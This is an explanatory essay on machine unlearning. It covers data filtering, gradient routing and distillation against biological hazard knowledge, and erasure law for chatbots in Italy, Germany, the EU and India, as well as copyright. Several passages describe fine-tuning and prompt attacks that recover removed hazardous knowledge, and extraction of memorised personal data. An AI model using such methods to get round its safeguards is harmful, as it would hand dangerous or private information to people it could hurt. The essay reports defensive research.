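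The strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the general text and 9.4% from the final stage, where the weaker filter removed 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. To make up for the missing text, the filtered models trained on the remaining text slightly more than once.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. When they scored each answer to the WMDP biology questions separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking lowered scores somewhat more than filtering did.

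Filtering had a much larger advantage under attack. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the biology text that filtering was meant to exclude, over about 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant, withstanding more than ten times as much of this training as models with the earlier safeguards. This fits the idea that an attacker had to teach the filtered models the subject from the beginning, rather than recover knowledge still in the model, as with the earlier safeguards.

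The attack still took fairly little computation, about 17 hours on two processors, so a well-funded group could do far more. The filter also had an advantage because its key terms came from the same collection of documents that supplied the attack, and that collection is closely tied to the test questions. The filter might miss more of a subject for which no such collection exists. The models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model answered only half of the public biology questions correctly, compared with 63.7% for Zephyr. A more capable model might learn more from whatever hazardous text a filter missed.

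O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping this would work better than leaving a gap in their knowledge. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and added the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspected that the biology-like text had helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

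Filtered models can still use a text in the prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking. Models with both defenses resisted answering even when the prompt included the relevant abstract, but none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a company that keeps its weights private could train a model without the hazardous material, then let only trusted users connect it to a database of that material, which the model could learn from through its prompt. But filtering training data can't remove knowledge from a model that already exists, and a developer who later decides that another subject is hazardous has to train the model again.

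### Removable parts and new copies

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to train on hazardous text but control where in the network the model learns it. Ordinary training calculates how to change each weight by sending an error signal backwards through the network. Gradient routing assigns a number αᵢ,ₑ to each training example i and connection e, and multiplies the signal by it:

signal passed back = αᵢ,ₑ × ordinary signal.

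In most of the paper's applications this number is 1 or 0, so a connection either passes the signal or blocks it. Suppose a developer sets aside 5% of a network and blocks the signal from hazardous text in the rest. That text can then change only the weights in the 5%, which the developer can delete after training.

Unlike SISA's separate models, the two parts train together, so the rest of the network may come to depend on the part the developer plans to delete. As with filtering, the developer also has to recognise at least some of the hazardous text, here to route it. But one training run could produce two versions of the model, one complete and one without the hazardous part. This would suit Li and colleagues' proposal to give approved users more access.

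Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method to an existing model. They then use distillation, training a new model, the student, to imitate the altered model's outputs. The student starts with random weights and acquires the wanted abilities but not the ones that unlearning had suppressed.

Imitation had failed in the other experiment because the student already had the unwanted knowledge in its weights. Even when it learned to copy a model that had never been trained on that information, the unlearning was easy to reverse. A student with random weights has no such knowledge to recover, and it can't copy knowledge that the unlearned model's outputs don't reveal. If those outputs still reveal some of it, the student may learn that too.

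Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The student starts as a copy of the unlearned model with random noise added to its weights. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but it leaves the student with more to relearn. Lee and colleagues reported that UNDO made unlearning more robust on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, with models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues' own models were about 14 times as large, and their attacks ran 20 times as long.

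Distillation could be easy to adopt because companies already use it widely and would only have to add an unlearning step beforehand. But a distilled or filtered model can still learn from its prompt and may still be able to deduce an answer, so neither method resolves the objections of Shumailov, Barez and their colleagues.

### What developers disclosed

By 2025 leading developers were taking the risk more seriously. Anthropic, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI, as a precaution, treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

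Several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had also mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of them explained precisely what they had removed, how they had found it, how much there was or how they had checked the result. Outsiders therefore could not judge how much protection the filtering provided. This uncertainty matters most for models with published weights, because a company that keeps its weights private can also monitor users and block dangerous requests.

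## Erasure law and generative models, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, regulators and courts had to work out how demands to remove personal data and copyrighted works apply to chatbots. These demands came from outside the companies building the models, whereas developers mostly decided for themselves which hazardous knowledge to remove. European authorities disagreed about whether a language model contains personal data at all, and an Italian fine over ChatGPT failed on jurisdictional grounds.

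### Italy's orders to OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy. In April it published its conditions for lifting the ban, listed in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to explain how ChatGPT used personal data and give people an easy way to object. It also had to let anyone, including non-users, have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

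This condition concerned what the service generated. The Garante did not order OpenAI to retrain or alter a model.

OpenAI agreed to the conditions, and Fortune (2023) reported on 28 April that ChatGPT was available in Italy again. According to Security Affairs, the company gave everyone in Europe an online form to opt out of having their data used for training. It also set up a way to have inaccurate information erased, but said that correcting it was technically impossible for now.

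OpenAI said that if ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for someone who had never used it, the company could erase the wrong date but could not make the model give the right one. Erasure probably meant blocking the answer, since a company that can't correct a date in a model presumably can't remove it either. The opt-out form could keep the person's data out of later training, but it would not change a model that OpenAI had already trained.

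The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had given people too little information, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not run a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered. None of the alleged violations was a refusal to erase someone's data.

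On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the decision because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante opened formal proceedings.

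The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed by that date. The judge replied that the law made no such distinction, and that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision. She did not rule on OpenAI's remaining objections, including its challenge to the finding about the legal basis for training.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the annulled decision the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. PPC Land, a trade publication, says the one-stop shop has concentrated power in a single country and given companies a reason to set up there. For someone who wants her data removed from ChatGPT, the judgment settles only that the Irish authority would normally lead the case.

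### Whether a language model stores personal data

Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that some models are personal data. But in July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data, and that nobody can therefore demand erasure from the model itself.

The argument starts with how language models split text into tokens. The authority's example is "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"). A typical program splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In some contexts "ller" is likely to follow "Mü", and in others "he" is, which gives "Mühe", the German word for effort. The full name is not stored anywhere, and no fragment refers to Mia Müller. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but the authority said that these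 point to a particular person or thing, unlike tokens and the relationships between them.

This argument seems too broad, because it would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. A text file stores a name as numbers, one for each letter, and none of those numbers refers to anyone. The file still contains personal data because a program can turn the numbers back into the name. A language model can likewise reproduce passages it has memorised, as GPT-2 did with the contact details of private individuals. The authority pointed out that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set from a model, but a person asking for deletion cares only about the passage about her.

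The authority also argued that extracting such passages is too difficult to matter legally. Under EU case law, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is legal and doesn't take disproportionate effort. Extraction requires expertise, and an attacker needs the training data to confirm that a passage was memorized and not made up. Researchers had reported an attack that cost $200. The authority objected that the $200 covered 25 million queries but not the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text.

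A stranger looking for anyone's data would need expertise and the training data, both of which the developer already has. A woman who sees her own telephone number in an answer doesn't need nine terabytes of text to recognise it.

According to Hamburg's data protection authority, people can ask the company that runs a chatbot to erase their data from its inputs and outputs. The developer must also respect their rights while training the model, but other companies may still use the model even if the developer trained it unlawfully. The authority advised organisations to install filters and other protection against the extraction of personal data, although it doubted that anything extracted would count as personal data.

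Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report. Other German authorities disagreed with Hamburg. Baden-Württemberg's authority said that someone may be identifiable from data coded as numbers (A&O Shearman, *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*). In July 2025 the federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

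### A separate test for each model

In September 2024 the Irish authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which exists to make national authorities apply the GDPR consistently. The answer came that December in EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and told authorities to judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

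- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The authority must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It relies on the developer's documentation, which might describe how the developer kept personal data out of the training set or how the model withstood known attacks.

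Suppose a user asks a chatbot an ordinary question about a town, and it recites the home address of a woman who lives there from its training data. Under Hamburg's position, she could demand that the company block the answer. Under the Board's test, the answer is strong evidence that the model is not anonymous. If it is not, the model itself would contain her personal data, and she could argue that the developer had to erase that data from the model if one of the grounds in Article 17 applied.

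A filter would probably not make the model anonymous. It makes the address harder to obtain through the chatbot, but the test covers what the developer could do, and the developer can run the model without the filter. Changing the weights might make the model pass if serious attempts to extract the address failed. Researchers have recovered many supposedly forgotten facts, so a developer who tried only plain questions would have a weak case that the model is anonymous. A model that counts as anonymous one year might also fail the test the next if someone invents a better attack.

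The Board also considered what happens after a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully:

- If the same developer goes on to use a model that still contains the data, authorities must decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
- If another company uses such a model, authorities should ask whether it made suitable checks first, for instance on where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a violation. Hamburg would hold only the developer responsible.
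- If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. The unlawful training should then have no effect on its later use.

The last case gives developers a legal reason to want effective unlearning. If a developer could show that a method had removed every extractable trace of personal data, it could keep a model it had trained unlawfully. Developers have less scope to do this under American orders to delete whole models. Removal is hard to prove because the developer has to show that data about anyone in the training set are very unlikely to come out of the model, whereas most unlearning methods target a chosen forget set.

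### Erasure in ordinary organisations

The Board also looked at how organisations handle the right to erasure in general. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) combines the findings of 32 authorities, which received answers from 764 organisations during 2025. Most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. More than half of the answers came from public bodies such as local councils, so these figures provide little information about companies that run chatbots.

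The Board identified seven recurring problems, none of them specific to trained models. They included missing procedures, untrained staff, and uncertainty about when an organisation may refuse a request. Many organisations did not delete data from backups and gave no reason. Some anonymised records instead of deleting them but used ineffective techniques, and some treated closing an online account as erasure.

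Some organisations also struggled to identify which data a request covered, and they would need to know this to use SISA or the other exact unlearning methods.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would require developers to remove sensitive data, such as health information, that they find in their training data or in a model. If removal took disproportionate effort, a developer could comply by preventing the data from being used to produce outputs instead.

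### A right to be forgotten in Delhi

On 29 May 2026 the Delhi High Court held in *Laksh Singh Yadav v Union of India* that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. Mishra (2026) explains in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* that people can now ask for personal information in online court records to be removed or masked if continued access disproportionately harms their privacy, dignity or reputation.

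Suppose a court acquitted a man of theft years ago, and a website now masks his name in the judgment. A chatbot that searches the web will find the masked version, but a model trained on the original judgment may still link his name to the charge. Lawyers disagree about what the ruling would require of the model's developer, if it applies at all.

Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Mishra that models cannot currently forget specific data completely, and he thought the law should focus on stopping them from revealing it. Anshul Verma of SKV Law Offices went further, saying that AI companies should filter outputs, keep auditable records, leave the data out of future training, and consider machine unlearning "where feasible".

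Narendran's approach suits the harm the court recognised, which comes from other people being able to find the information. If a chatbot never reveals the charge to anyone, the man has most of what he wanted. Delisting after the Google Spain ruling worked similarly.

The ruling may also go further than India's data protection statute, which excludes some publicly available information, including information disclosed in court proceedings. Mishra's experts expected enforcement to be the hardest part, because a regulator may be unable to tell whether a developer trained a model on someone's data or has carried out a request to erase it.

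### Removal on copyright grounds

Songwriters, publishers and artists have reason to demand removal of their work even when it contains nothing private, because they want control over it and usually payment for it.

GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could recite the lyrics of well-known German songs. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour in *GEMA v OpenAI*. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that both holding them in the model's parameters and reciting them in the chatbot's answers counted as copying.

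The ruling is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg authority's account of how models work, although the two concern different laws. A court that finds a song in a model's parameters, even though the model stores only numbers, has little reason to say that the parameters could never contain someone's address. The ruling also weakens the case for relying on filters, because a filter stops the model from outputting the song but leaves the copy in the model.

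The music industry also became interested in unlearning because AI companies were offering it in negotiations. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) describes companies reassuring musicians that they can always remove a song later. Chris Castle, who writes about music policy, calls this promise practically fiction and has started an online collection of research on the subject. He warns that a contract to leave songs out of future training does not show that they have been removed from an existing model.

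Castle's distinction is sound and applies equally to OpenAI's opt-out form. His broader claim is somewhat too strong, since a company that splits its training data into shards, or logs its training as Abdullah X did, can remove a song exactly. The company has to prepare for this before training, so a musician could reasonably ask for evidence that it did. Houghton advises insisting on permission and payment before training, which the industry would want even if unlearning worked perfectly.

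Even exact removal may not satisfy a copyright holder. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that its creators trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him when asked, though the character appeared in its training data only in personal photographs.

A developer also cannot write a filter that matches copyright law exactly. American courts usually ask whether an output is "substantially similar" to the original in its expression, and they decide this case by case. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem for some pictures but not others. Bogen and colleagues note that a method that suppresses pictures similar to one image of Mickey Mouse may not work for another image of him, let alone for other Disney characters. Some of the copying involved in training may also be lawful, because American courts have often treated copies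 made in the process of creating something new as fair use. The developer may then have no duty to remove the original from the training data, but may still be liable for an output that resembles it too closely.

### Two aims that a law can have

Bogen and colleagues use such cases to distinguish removing training data from suppressing outputs, and argue more generally that neither guarantees the other. The group consists of more than thirty researchers and lawyers from universities, AI companies and other organisations.

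A language model retrained without any document that contains a certain telephone number could still produce that number by chance, because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. If the law prohibits only disclosure, the developer may have gone to great expense and still be at risk. Training a model never to recite the number does not remove it from the weights, so a developer who does this has probably not complied with a law that requires removal of the training data, however well the suppression works.

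They add that controlling a model's outputs doesn't control how people use them, since someone can use an innocent answer for a harmful purpose. Removal and suppression can also affect material that nobody meant to target. They therefore doubt that unlearning alone will ever achieve full legal compliance.

They also think that requiring a company to delete a whole model because one person asks would probably stretch Article 17 of the GDPR too far. They note that many papers on unlearning assume the article covers trained models, although this is still in dispute.

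Verma and some of the other lawyers Mishra interviewed are more open to unlearning. Shiv Sapra, a partner at Kochhar & Co., suggested that a company might have to combine deleting source data with output filters, changes to the model and a record of what it had done. None of the lawyers claimed that unlearning was enough. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning may have limited benefits, and they ask judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations for companies that make their best effort. The two sides are closer than the title *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* implies.

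They leave open how much a best effort should count, which depends on the law. A best effort fits a right like the one in Delhi, which weighs the harm to a person against other interests. It fits Article 17 less well, because a controller must erase the data even when that is expensive. If a model does contain someone's personal data, a company that has tried an unreliable method and kept good records has still not erased that data.

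A combined approach also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on unlearning research, because developers regularly replace their models. A company can filter an answer and delete its source from the training data today, then train its next model from scratch without that source. The person gets quick protection from disclosure and, eventually, removal from the model. This fails if the company builds each new version on the old one's weights, keeps offering the old model, or has published weights that others have already copied.

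### What a chatbot deletes when asked to forget

Many chatbots remember facts about their users and can delete those facts on request, which users may mistake for making the model forget. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that this kind of memory almost never changes the model. The application saves notes about the user in ordinary storage and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads before it answers.

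If a user mentions that she can't eat gluten, an AI assistant may save this and use it months later when she asks for a restaurant. The company can find, correct and delete the note like any other customer record, and Loomba and Leong say that the usual legal duties may apply to it. These duties can extend to the assistant's conclusions. If she asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant wrongly records that she can eat gluten, California's privacy law may treat that inference as her personal information too.

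Deleting the note is much easier than unlearning because the application kept it separate from the model. The deletion doesn't affect anything the model learned about her in training, for example from an old blog post where she mentioned the same allergy.
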